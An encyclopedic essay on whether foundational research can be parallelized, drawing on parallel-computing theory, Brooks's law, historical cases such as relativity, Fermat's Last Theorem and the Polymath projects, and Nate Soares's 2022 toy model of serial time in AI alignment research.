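# Serial research time: whether foundational insight can be parallelized or compressed

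## What serial research time is and how it limits a project

Serial research time is the time taken by steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. Some alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, hold that the theory alignment needs will take many such steps, and that adding staff cannot replace the years those steps require. Others answer that theory has sometimes advanced very fast, and that AI systems doing the research could finish the steps sooner if they thought faster than people. Computer designers and software managers had developed most of the vocabulary for the underlying problem by the 1980s.

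A theory that needs 100 person-years of work takes 100 people one year only if they can work on all its parts at the same time. If the work consists of 100 independent cases, each a year long, every person can take one and they all finish together. If each year's work builds on the previous year's findings, only one person can work at a time, and the theory takes 100 calendar years however many people are on staff. Most theories presumably lie somewhere between. To estimate calendar time from person-years of effort, a planner has to know which steps depend on earlier ones and how long those chains are.

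### Total work and depth

Programmers face the same problem when they divide a computation among processors, and they can state it exactly. Leiserson's *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* represents a program as a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an instruction, and an arrow from one to another means that the first must finish before the second can begin. The total work is the number of points. The depth, which Leiserson calls "span", is the number of points along the longest path of arrows, and it equals the least time the program can take with unlimited processors of a given speed.

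Suppose a small theory consists of six results, each of which takes one researcher one year. Result A fixes a definition. Results B, C, D and E are theorems about what A defines, so work on them can't start until A is finished, but they don't depend on one another. Result F combines the four theorems, so work on it can't start until all four are finished. The total work is six person-years. The longest chain runs from A through any one theorem to F, so the depth is three years.

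One researcher needs six years. Three researchers need four. In the first year, one of them settles A while the other two have nothing useful to do. They prove three theorems in the second year and the remaining one in the third, then complete F in the fourth. Four researchers need three years, and adding more would not shorten that.

Any project with n workers takes at least its total work divided by n, and at least its depth. If all steps are equally long and the team works through the diagram layer by layer, the project takes at most its depth plus (total work − depth)/n. For three workers and the six results, that is 3 + 3/3, or the four years just counted. The greatest speed-up that any number of workers can bring is total work divided by depth, which here is two. People tend to overestimate this speed-up. Leiserson's own example has 18 instructions and a longest chain of nine, so its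 greatest speed-up is also two, though he admits that the diagram looks to him as if it should allow more.

If the longest chain in the theory of 100 person-years is 20 one-year steps, ten people need between 20 and 28 years to finish it. Either a hundred or ten thousand people would need 20 years.

### Amdahl's law

Often nobody can draw the diagram, but someone is willing to guess what share of the work would split. Call that parallelizable share p, and suppose that it divides perfectly among n workers while the rest runs one step at a time. If a single worker takes one unit of time, n workers take 1 − p for the serial part and p/n for the remainder, so that

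speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

With p = 0.9 and ten workers, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. With a thousand workers it is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, so a hundred times as many workers less than doubles the pace. The theory of 100 person-years would therefore take 19 years with ten people, a little over ten with a thousand, and never less than ten. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), and this limit is very sensitive to the guess for p. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit from ten to a hundred. Leiserson points out that the law is a special case of the diagram in which the serial share sets a minimum depth.

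The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went to "housekeeping", or data management, which seemed to be sequential. He thought designers of a special-purpose machine might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. Applied to research, this suggests that a field that grows only by hiring will soon be limited by the work it cannot divide among people.

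Amdahl's argument was a poor forecast for computing. Leiserson recalls that sceptics used it through the 1970s and 1980s to dismiss parallel machines, but a great many programs have since run much faster on them. One reason is that the law holds the size of the problem fixed. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel remarked that when the problem grows along with the machine, the sequential part can shrink to a negligible share. This helps anyone who wants more results of the same general kind, but it does much less for someone who needs one particular theory by a certain date. A field with ten times the people may prove ten times as many theorems and still wait just as long for one that depends on a chain of earlier results.

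### Brooks's law

Amdahl's formula also leaves out the extra work that additional workers create. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that men and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task without having to talk to one another, as in reaping wheat. Some tasks cannot be split at all. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned. Most software projects fall in between, and adding people to them creates two kinds of extra work. Every newcomer needs training, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Coordination grows faster, because n people who must all coordinate with one another form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is three pairs for three people and 45 for ten.

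In an example from Brooks, managers estimate a job at 12 person-months and give it to three people for four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the managers add two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves two people to do the work. At the end of that month, five people have one month to finish about seven person-months of work, plus the extra work of redividing a three-way job into five parts and testing the result. The product comes out about as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks generalized from such cases, in his words "Oversimplifying outrageously", to state Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

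Brooks thought that small teams waste less effort but are too slow for very large projects, which therefore need large teams. OS/360 took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with over 1,000 people working on it at the peak. Brooks reckoned that 200 people would have needed 25 years to build it, even if people and months were interchangeable. A team of ten would still have needed ten years, even on the generous assumption that each member was 49 times as productive as normal.

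Writers disagree about how well the law holds. McConnell (1999) asked what "later" means when the original schedule was off by more than 100%, since nobody knows when the project would have finished without the new staff. An article in Communications of the ACM (2019) accepts that 36 developers cannot do in one month what three do in a year, but argues that it doesn't follow that adding people always causes delay. The large data sets address a related question, how output per member changes with team size. Gote and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, examined 201 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that output per member falls as teams grow; on six of their eight measures, it was highest for a team of one. A replication, *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), ran the central analyses with four different software tools and found the negative correlation with each. By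 contrast, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) cites work by Murić and colleagues on projects with fewer than 20 contributors, where output grew more than in proportion to team size, though the effect weakened above ten members.

Falling output per head is a weaker finding than Brooks's law. A team that doubles from five people to ten and loses 30% of its output per head still produces 40% more in total. These findings are also correlations across projects that differ in many other ways, and none of the projects was an attempt to build a theory. Brooks's point about training probably carries over best to theoretical research. A newcomer to a theoretical field has to understand the existing framework before extending it, and that understanding can't be divided among several people. When a researcher has to learn a colleague's result before building on it, that learning is also a step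 in the chain.

### Four ways to finish sooner

A project can finish earlier if it has more workers, if its workers are faster, if someone finds a route with a shorter chain of dependent steps, or if someone skips steps through luck or by borrowing from another field. Adding workers doesn't shorten the chain. Faster workers complete each step in less time, and a shorter route or skipped steps reduce the number of steps that must be done in order.

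Serial speed is how fast one researcher, human or AI, gets through dependent steps compared with a human. A researcher with a serial speed of ten would finish the 20-year chain in two years if every step ran at that speed.

A better route is to change the chain itself. Adding up 1,024 numbers in a single pass takes 1,023 additions, each of which depends on the one before. Blelloch and Maggs (1996), in *Parallel Algorithms*, instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. This still takes 1,023 additions, but the chain is now only ten rounds long. Adding two very long numbers is a less obvious case, because the method taught in school needs the carry from each column before it can finish the next. Burch (2009), in *Introduction to parallel & distributed algorithms*, sets out a fast parallel method that first sorts the columns by how they handle a carry. Two digits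 that add up to ten or more always send a carry to the left, digits that add up to exactly nine pass on a carry if one arrives, and digits that add up to less stop it. Each column can be sorted without knowing the results of the others. Two neighbouring columns then combine into a block that behaves in one of the same three ways, and blocks combine into larger blocks, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits.

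Putting more people on the schoolbook method would not have produced that result. In *Data Parallel Algorithms*, Hillis and Steele (1986) reported success with several problems that at first seem inherently serial, which is a reason to doubt first impressions of how many sequential steps a problem needs. Still, some chains of steps do seem hard to shorten. Nobody knows how to work out the output of an arbitrary circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates in drastically fewer sequential steps than going through it layer by layer, and most theorists doubt that such a method exists.

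Skipped steps are harder to plan for. A researcher might guess the right definition before proving the intermediate results that would have suggested it, or learn that people in another field worked out the needed mathematics decades ago. In the six-result theory, taking result A from existing work would cut the depth from three years to two.

Adding people does not shorten any given chain of dependent steps, but they can try several routes at once, and each adds another chance of a lucky guess. If one researcher has a 1% chance per year of finding a shortcut, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent researchers will find one that year is about 63%. It is probably much lower if they had the same teachers and read the same papers. Nobody has a dependency diagram for an unfinished theory, as a programmer does for a program before it runs. History records the routes people took,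 which may have been much longer than necessary.

### Agent foundations

Within alignment research, people most often expect a long chain in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals, optimization and reasoning are. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out an agenda for the field at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, aiming to develop the basic concepts and theory that engineers of safe AI systems would later need. Most researchers in the field think they are short of foundational insight, meaning new concepts or frameworks that let them state a problem properly, as distinct from solutions to problems already stated. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) explains that the field uses mathematics to study something in the real world but does not yet know which mathematical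 objects are the right ones. Altair's model is the theory of computation, in which theorists could settle important questions without building anything once Alan Turing and others had a good definition of computing. A critic replied that computation may be unusual in how neatly it can be formalized, and that a theory of agents which nobody tests on humans or present AI systems may describe neither. Some people within the field also have doubts. *We are confused about agency* puts about 65% on the view that "confused" is the wrong word, since decision theory, learning theory and related fields probably contain most of the necessary concepts already. One reply compares this to telling physicists before Einstein that their equations for space and time worked well enough. If concepts are missing, they correspond to result A in the six-result theory, and researchers cannot divide up the theorems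 until someone has found them.

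## How long new frameworks took in mathematics and physics before AI

People who disagree about how long a theory of agents will take tend to argue from how long older theories took. Soares, for example, cites Einstein and the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. General relativity took Einstein eight years, while a few dozen physicists worked out quantum mechanics in about two. It is hard to say what these durations imply about depth.

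### Why elapsed years only limit depth from above

If people working at human speed finished a theory in eight years, then the steps that had to be done in sequence, starting from what they already knew, took at most eight years. The shortest possible sequence may have taken much less time. Researchers also teach, work on other problems, wait to hear about results, and spend months on mistakes that a colleague might have spotted. Sometimes nobody works on a problem because everyone thinks it hopeless. All of this adds to the elapsed time, but much of it isn't needed to reach the theory.

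A single fast case can refute the claim that new frameworks always take decades. But the fact that a framework took decades does not show that it had to. To show that, a historian would have to ask, for each step, whether anyone could have taken it earlier.

### General relativity

Einstein had the first idea for general relativity in 1907, while writing a review article on special relativity. Bodies of different weights fall at the same rate, and he proposed to explain this by treating gravity and acceleration as locally equivalent. Straumann (2011) writes in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* that until 1911 Einstein apparently worked mainly on quantum problems and published nothing more about gravity, though he later recalled that he had "pondered ceaselessly" on it from 1909. He returned to it in 1911, when he realized that astronomers should be able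 to observe gravity bending light. By August 1912 he was convinced that gravity arises from the geometry of spacetime, but he still had no equations relating that geometry to matter and did not know the mathematics he needed to write them.

Einstein turned to Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who was now a professor of mathematics. Grossmann searched the literature and found that the mathematics Einstein needed already existed. Bernhard Riemann had lectured on the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a calculus for it around 1900. Einstein could use these results instead of developing them himself. The calculus had been available for about twelve years before anyone built a theory of gravity on it.

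In a surviving notebook from the following months, Einstein considered equations to which he would return in November 1915, according to *Genesis of general relativity* (2012). Straumann adds that he also wrote down the correct equations for weak fields, and thinks he came very close to the final theory. One of his main reasons for abandoning this approach was that these equations made space slightly curved even around a weak, unchanging source, where he was convinced it had to be flat. He had warned in an earlier paper that this assumption might be wrong. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different theory, whose equations did not hold in all coordinate systems. Einstein saw his mistake about flat space only in November 1915, while calculating the orbit of Mercury. Straumann estimates that he lost almost three years. The notebook contains equations without explanations, as *Was Einstein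 a Lone Genius?* (2023) points out, so any account of Einstein's reasons involves some guesswork.

Of the eight years, Einstein spent about three and a half mostly on other things and almost three on the consequences of an error. He nearly solved the problem only about eighteen months after resuming it. That figure probably underestimates the serial time required, because some of the early pondering may have been necessary, and the 1913 theory already contained nearly all the elements of the final one. But he had only one close collaborator in 1912, and a third person who distrusted the flat-space assumption might have saved them considerable time.

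### The foundations of analysis

Mathematicians used calculus for about 150 years without agreeing on what its basic terms meant. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a textbook that based the subject on limits. The book included a proof that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite value at every point, the sum is also continuous. Niels Henrik Abel remarked in 1826 that certain trigonometric series were exceptions. Cauchy's proof needed a stronger condition, now called uniform convergence, under which the sum approaches its value at the same rate everywhere. Karl Weierstrass used this condition in an 1841 manuscript that he did not publish until 1894. George Stokes and Philipp Seidel each found a version of it in the late 1840s, and Cauchy corrected his theorem in 1853.

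Cauchy had also taken for granted that the number line has no gaps, which nobody could prove without a definition of the real numbers. Richard Dedekind found a definition in November 1858, while teaching calculus in Zürich, and published it in 1872. Georg Cantor published a different one the same year. By then Weierstrass was teaching all of calculus in its modern form in Berlin, and it spread largely through his students.

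This work could have taken much less than fifty years. Dedekind waited fourteen years to publish his definition, and Weierstrass's manuscript, if published, might have saved Stokes and Seidel from having to work out uniform convergence themselves. The definition of the real numbers doesn't depend on uniform convergence, so different people could have worked on the two at the same time. Bernard Bolzano had already run into the gap in the number line in an 1817 pamphlet, but few people read it.

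Even so, this case offers better evidence for serial insight than its slow pace. Cauchy did not know he lacked the concept of uniform convergence. Mathematicians noticed the need for it because they were studying trigonometric series, which physicists used to describe heat, and found counterexamples to a theorem they had trusted. Hiring a hundred mathematicians in 1821 to complete the foundations of analysis would not have helped much unless some of them had gone looking for such counterexamples.

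### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. Pierre de Fermat claimed a proof around 1637. Andrew Wiles therefore started with a long-established problem, but he had to develop new theory to solve it. *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995) gives an unusually frank and well-dated account of how he did so.

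The proof depends on a conjecture from the 1950s and 1960s, which links elliptic curves (given by a certain kind of cubic equation) to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a counterexample to Fermat would yield an elliptic curve with no matching modular form. Jean-Pierre Serre made the suggestion precise, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. Wiles started work at once. In an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize, he recalled that he had put Fermat aside as a graduate student because the methods he knew were "tired".

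After several months, Wiles realized that he could start from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell if he worked with the prime 3 instead of 2. In the late 1980s he translated the problem into the language of rings, using a theory that Barry Mazur was developing. In the autumn of 1989 he gave one separable piece to a student, Ravi Ramakrishna, who finished it two years later. In the spring of 1991, after reading a paper by Ernst Kunz and an account by John Tate of work by Grothendieck, Wiles found a way to compare the two kinds of ring in his argument, which was the turning point. That August he learned of a new construction by Matthias Flach and abandoned his own approach to the remaining problem to extend Flach's. He announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993, but by the autumn he knew that the extension of Flach's method had a gap. Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994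 to try to repair it. On 19 September 1994, Wiles saw that the approach he had abandoned in 1991 would work.

The three years Wiles spent on this wrong turn were not entirely lost. His final argument used certain special primes whose importance he had noticed only in the autumn of 1992, while trying to extend Flach's work. It also generalized a result that Ehud de Shalit had explained to him at the Cambridge conference. Had Wiles stuck to his original approach, he would have needed to find both some other way. It would therefore be a mistake to measure depth by subtracting every failed attempt from the elapsed time. The same caution applies to Einstein's three years.

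Wiles kept the project largely secret until 1993, and isolation probably slowed him down. Several of his breakthroughs came from reading or hearing about someone else's work, and questions from Nick Katz and Luc Illusie, who were checking the proof, led him to discover the gap. Neglect seems to have delayed the proof further before he began. According to the Abel Prize citation (2016), mathematicians widely believed the conjecture about elliptic curves to be completely inaccessible, and few people devote years to a problem of that kind. Proving the theorem took about 357 years from Fermat's marginal note, but for over 300 of them nobody could have attempted Wiles's route, because the conjecture at its centre had not yet been proposed.

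### Quantum mechanics

By the early 1920s physicists had a theory of the atom that combined classical orbits with rules about which orbits electrons could occupy, but it failed for most atoms. In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed giving up the orbits and calculating only with quantities that experimenters could observe. Max Born recognized Heisenberg's arrays of numbers as matrices, and by November the two of them and Pascual Jordan had worked out a full theory. Wolfgang Pauli soon used it to derive the spectrum of hydrogen. In January 1926 Erwin Schrödinger began publishing a theory based on waves, and within months he showed that it was equivalent to the matrix theory. Born interpreted the waves as probabilities that summer, and Heisenberg published the uncertainty principle in 1927.

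Each of these steps except Schrödinger's first depended on another from the previous year or so, so the depth of this stretch of work was at most two years. This is strong evidence that a new framework need not take long once the right first step exists. Researchers built on each other's results very quickly. Joas (2025), in *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics*, attributes the theory to close exchange between Göttingen, Copenhagen and Munich, which had been sending each other young students since the early 1920s, and contrasts this with relativity, which centred on Einstein. According to an abstract for a talk at UBC Chemistry, more than 200 publications appeared within 18 months of Heisenberg's paper, most of them by scientists under 30 without permanent posts, who often exchanged ideas in Copenhagen before publishing them. Later steps probably did not depend on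 most of these papers, since the core steps above involve only five people.

The two-year figure also depends on counting from 1925. Küçük (2025), in *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics*, starts in 1900, when Max Planck proposed that matter emits radiation in discrete amounts, which makes the time to the same endpoint 27 years. According to AIP (2025), the origin of quantum mechanics gets harder to pin down the more closely one looks. Physics Today's *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (2023) criticizes textbooks for still repeating a mythologized version of the history.

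General relativity seems to have taken longer than quantum mechanics mostly because people usually date relativity from its first idea and quantum mechanics from when the right framework emerged. Counted from the first idea, relativity took eight years and quantum mechanics took 27. Counted from the framework, which for Einstein means August 1912, relativity took a little over three years and quantum mechanics about two.

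### Grothendieck's seminar

In 1949 André Weil made a set of conjectures about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. He saw that they would follow from a theory like the one topologists use to count the holes in a shape, but no such theory existed for these equations. Serre took an important step towards it in 1955, and Grothendieck set out a plan for rebuilding algebraic geometry in 1958. During the 1960s he ran a seminar near Paris where he and others worked out the plan. Michael Artin, Jean-Louis Verdier and Grothendieck developed the theory Weil had wanted, while Jean Dieudonné helped Grothendieck write a treatise on the foundations. Pierre Deligne, who had come to the seminar as a student, proved the last of the conjectures in 1973. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the Weil conjectures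 as having taken 24 years to prove.

This case comes closest of those here to a team building a foundation on purpose. Grothendieck supplied many of the central definitions, and others could then prove theorems about them and write thousands of pages of notes, which one person could hardly have done in a decade. In the terms of the six-result theory, Grothendieck found result A and the seminar divided up B to E. It's much less clear that the seminar shortened the search for the definitions, because each set tended to rest on the previous one and the group depended heavily on one person's sense of direction.

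Grothendieck had expected to prove Weil's remaining conjecture by first proving several conjectures of his own. Deligne proved it without them, by combining the new theory with an idea from the study of modular forms. If the seminar had estimated the remaining depth in 1970 by counting the steps on Grothendieck's route, its estimate would have been far too high.

### The Polymath projects

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help prove the density Hales–Jewett theorem in the comments of his blog. The theorem concerns a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. It states that if there are enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the cells, however small, must complete a line. A proof existed, but it used difficult methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. Dozens of mathematicians contributed, and Gowers announced an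 outline of a proof after six weeks, according to *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014), an account by participants in a later project. Writing up the proof took closer to six months.

The later project began in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest possible bound, and within weeks several people had lowered it by making small changes to his argument. Terence Tao and others then organized the work. By June they had five groups. Two improved different estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, a third combined these estimates, a fourth turned the combined estimate into a requirement on sets of whole numbers, and a fifth looked for the narrowest set that met the requirement. Tao compares this to a factory production line. When one group made an advance,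 the next used it right away, and for several weeks the bound fell daily. The participants later automated some of the hand-overs with a database and a few lines of code. After about three months the bound stood at 4,680, roughly 15,000 times smaller than Zhang's.

One participant, Andrew Sutherland, credits this speed partly to the way the problem split naturally into more or less independent parts. It also had a number that everyone could try to lower. The group's paper was 163 pages long, and Tao remarks that nobody had needed to take in all of it during the research. Another participant, Wouter Castryck, admitted that he did not follow every detail. Emmanuel Kowalski, who checked the draft line by line, warned that a long paper of this kind could easily contain serious errors without a leader as strong as Tao.

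In October 2013 James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate and had deliberately stayed out of the project, announced a bound of 600. He had returned to an idea he had failed to make work several months earlier. His method did not need Zhang's new estimates, which were the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. Tao had been reaching similar conclusions independently. Maynard then joined the project, which took about eight more months to lower the bound to 246.

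The groups had quickly lowered the bound using Zhang's approach, but individuals found the shorter route. This fits the view that teams are better at parallelizable work than at insight, though the team did more than make mechanical improvements. In its second phase, it was stuck for several weeks trying to raise a measure of efficiency above 2, moving only from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951, before someone found a trick that raised it to 2.018. But none of this work created a new framework, and several other Polymath projects started promisingly and then stalled. One of them produced a partial result but did not find a faster method of locating large primes.

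### Do new ideas have to wait for a new generation?

Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die", not because they are persuaded. If he was right, the time new frameworks took in the past includes the wait for one generation to replace another, which more or cleverer researchers could do little to shorten.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper from these scientists' laboratories in the five years before their deaths, they used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic and treated each group as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. They compared how the number of publications in these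 subfields changed after the deaths with how it changed over the same years in 31,142 subfields drawn from the work of 5,809 eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched the papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists by age.

Relative to the comparison subfields, papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Most of the additional papers came from people who had not been active in the subfield before. These papers drew on newer ideas, and an unusually large share became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the eminent scientists had been actively keeping others out, since only three of the 452 had sat on the main government funding panels in their last five years and only three had edited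 journals. More likely, outsiders had not wanted to challenge them. The newcomers did not publish more overall, so they appear to have moved from other topics.

These results support Planck on who sets a subfield's direction, but they give little reason to think that science as a whole speeds up when its leading figures die. The subfields were also narrow areas of ordinary biomedical research, and the study advises against applying the results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are much smaller. It also cites earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, the kind Planck probably had in mind. Physicists certainly adopted quantum mechanics before the older generation had died. A more modest lesson for theorists is that a dominant figure can discourage outsiders, who are most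 likely to bring in a result from another field that lets everyone skip several steps.

### Prerequisites or individuals

If discoveries happen soon after their prerequisites exist, several people should often make the same one at about the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922. They argued, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any one inventor. Kevin Kelly makes a similar argument in *Progression of the Inevitable*, adding that ancient societies on different continents developed technologies in much the same order. The sociologist Robert Merton suggested in the early 1960s that even a discovery with a single discoverer may have had rivals who stopped when they heard the news. Merton still thought genius mattered, because a great scientist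 makes many discoveries that other people would each have made eventually, and so does the work of several people.

Simultaneous discoveries can be common even when many possible discoveries go unmade, and a list of them doesn't show how many were missed. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared researchers to blindfolded people picking apples from a tree. Suppose that each possible discovery gets one independent attempt on average, and that the attempts land at random. By the Poisson distribution, about 37% of the possible discoveries get no attempt, 37% get one, and 26% get two or more. About 42% of the discoveries that are made are then simultaneous.

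Many of the standard examples are also inventions that people knew they wanted. (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent only hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Both men could describe what they were trying to build, whereas nobody in 1821 could have described uniform convergence.

Several of the mathematical and physical cases had more than one discoverer. At least three people found uniform convergence, Dedekind and Cantor both defined the real numbers, and physicists developed two forms of quantum mechanics within a year. David Hilbert came close to Einstein's final equations in November 1915, and historians still argue about how close, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. As far as anyone knows, nobody else was about to propose the idea that Einstein had brought to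 Zürich in 1912. Wiles does not seem to have had a close rival either.

The method that Maynard and Tao each found in 2013 built on work other mathematicians had published in 2009 and did not need Zhang's result, so in principle someone could have found it years earlier. They found it within months of each other, most likely because Zhang's success had made the problem look worth working on. Prerequisites generally seem to set the earliest possible date for a discovery, while attention and individual talent determine how much later it comes, which can be anywhere from months to decades.

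### How long conjectures stay open

Conjectures offer a larger sample, since each has a date when it was posed and, if it has been settled, a date when that happened. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports figures that AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. In these figures, the share of conjectures still open halves about every 117 years. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a similar list of 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been settled. They found that most of the data fit a constant chance of about 1% a year that an open conjecture is settled, which would give a half-life of 69 years. Individual conjectures vary widely. In the list by Kang and colleagues, the Adams conjecture took eight years to settle and the Heawood conjecture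 took 78.

Both lists leave out most conjectures proved within a few years, because those rarely become famous enough for Wikipedia. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it. Hisano and Sornette also found that the number of new conjectures has grown by about 2% a year, much like the world's population, and that with so little data this growth hides the true distribution. They gave a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, a famous question about the limits of efficient computation, by 2024, but nobody did.

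Even perfect data of this kind would not reveal depth. If every conjecture needed a long chain of steps that began on the day someone stated it, hardly any would be proved in the early years, and the yearly chance of a proof would then rise as the steps accumulated. A constant yearly chance is more like what we would see if each proof depended on a single lucky event. But a mixture of easy and hard problems, each with its own chain, could produce much the same curve, and so could mathematicians ignoring a problem for fifty years and then solving it in two.

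### The choice of examples

The examples people cite on either side come from a small set of famous successes. Someone who believes foundational insight requires a long chain of serial steps will think of Einstein and Wiles, while someone who doubts it will think of quantum mechanics and Polymath. Famous slow cases tend to involve one person working alone through a well-documented struggle, partly because that makes a better story. A hard theory that someone worked out in a few months may not seem hard in retrospect, so people forget to count it. The fast cases are also selected, since hardly anyone discusses the Polymath projects that stalled.

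Neither list includes theories that nobody finished. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and died in 1955 without one. A fair sample would include attempts like that, recorded as unfinished, and would set every case's starting point by the same rule before anyone looked at the result. No such sample of new frameworks seems to exist.

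## The 2022 claim that alignment theory needs serial years

Alignment researchers lack a fair sample of past theories, so they have mostly argued about serial time using simple models with invented numbers. The best-known model comes from a short July 2022 post by Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was answering people who admitted that their research sped up AI but said that its benefit to alignment outweighed the harm. Soares thought that most such work did more harm than good, because it gave up time in exchange for labour and he believed that alignment was mainly short of time.

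### The toy model

Soares supposes that it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces, and adding people can't shorten any of them. The figures are illustrations, not estimates, and Soares says his real picture of the field is more complicated.

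The 900 person-years divide into 180 five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares considers it more realistic to have 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also gives 900 useful person-years. The four long pieces take 25 years each. They would take 100 years in sequence, so they have to run in parallel, and the whole project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers have one year to spare. If someone then brings AGI forward by two years, the researchers have only 24 years and will fail, even if that person's work has completed all 900 person-years of the parallelizable part.

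The total work here is 1,000 years and the depth is 25 years, so the greatest possible speed-up is a factor of 40. Forty fully productive people are enough to reach it, with four on the long pieces and 36 doing five short pieces each. Amdahl's formula, with a tenth of the work serial, gives a minimum of 100 years because it treats the serial part as a single chain. Soares's conclusion depends more on the length of the longest piece than on how much of the work is serial.

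The order of the work also matters, because each year's delay in starting a long piece delays the whole project by a year, while the short pieces can wait until year 20 if 180 people are available by then. Soares therefore takes little comfort from the prospect of many talented people moving into alignment once AGI is close, since they could finish the short pieces but would be too late to start the long ones.

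Soares may have been too quick to assume that labour would be plentiful. One commenter estimated in 2023 that only about 300 people in the world were doing anything that sounded like AI safety. If one in twenty of their person-years is useful, as in Soares's more realistic figures, they amount to 15 productive people, who would need at least 67 years to finish the whole project. Extra labour would help a field of that size a great deal, although the field can add people later and cannot recover lost years.

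Losing two years seems decisive only because Soares put AGI 26 years away. If AGI is 40 years away, the loss does no harm in the model, and if it is 15 years away, the theory comes too late anyway. Since nobody knows how many serial years the theory needs or when AGI will arrive, the expected harm is the chance that the theory would have been ready in time with those two years but not without them. Suppose someone thinks the theory is equally likely to be ready at any time from 20 years before AGI to 20 years after it. Bringing AGI forward by two years then lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. That would be a terrible loss if human survival is at stake, but a researcher could weigh it against a project's other effects. One reader asked Soares for such numbers, and suspected that other effects, such as those on AI developers' attitudes, often matter more than the effect on dates.

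Soares did not expect AGI to take as long as 26 years. He wrote in a footnote that decades of further alignment work would require AGI to arrive later than his median guess, but that in the futures that go well, he expects people to have had more time. His advice was therefore mainly for those futures. One reader argued that if the theory takes decades and AGI does not, humanity probably fails whatever theorists do, so researchers should instead work on the possibility that Soares is wrong and that experiments on existing systems are enough. Both arguments focus on futures that researchers could still affect.

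### Which work has to be serial

Soares's clearest example of parallelizable work is "AI psychologizing". If engineers could build minds that people can understand, and good tools for inspecting them, a very large number of people could each study a different part of such a mind at the same time. He doubts the field will get that far, but if it does, he can imagine most of the person-years spent on alignment going into understanding the first such mind. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimization. Most alignment research lies in between. As a rule of thumb, he expects work to be more parallelizable the closer it is to observing how present systems behave and the less it depends on a good theoretical framework.

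One reason Soares gives for long chains of serial research is that a theory may need more than one generation of researchers. In his reading of the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics, a field often grows up around concepts that are subtly wrong. Students raised on those concepts learn enough from them to tackle what is still confusing, and are young enough to find a new way of looking at the problem. They replace the concepts, and their own students may have to do the same. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares thinks nobody will fit them into five years, however important the field has become by then. He calls even 25 years optimistic. That would leave about eight years per round, enough to train a student who then works for a few years.

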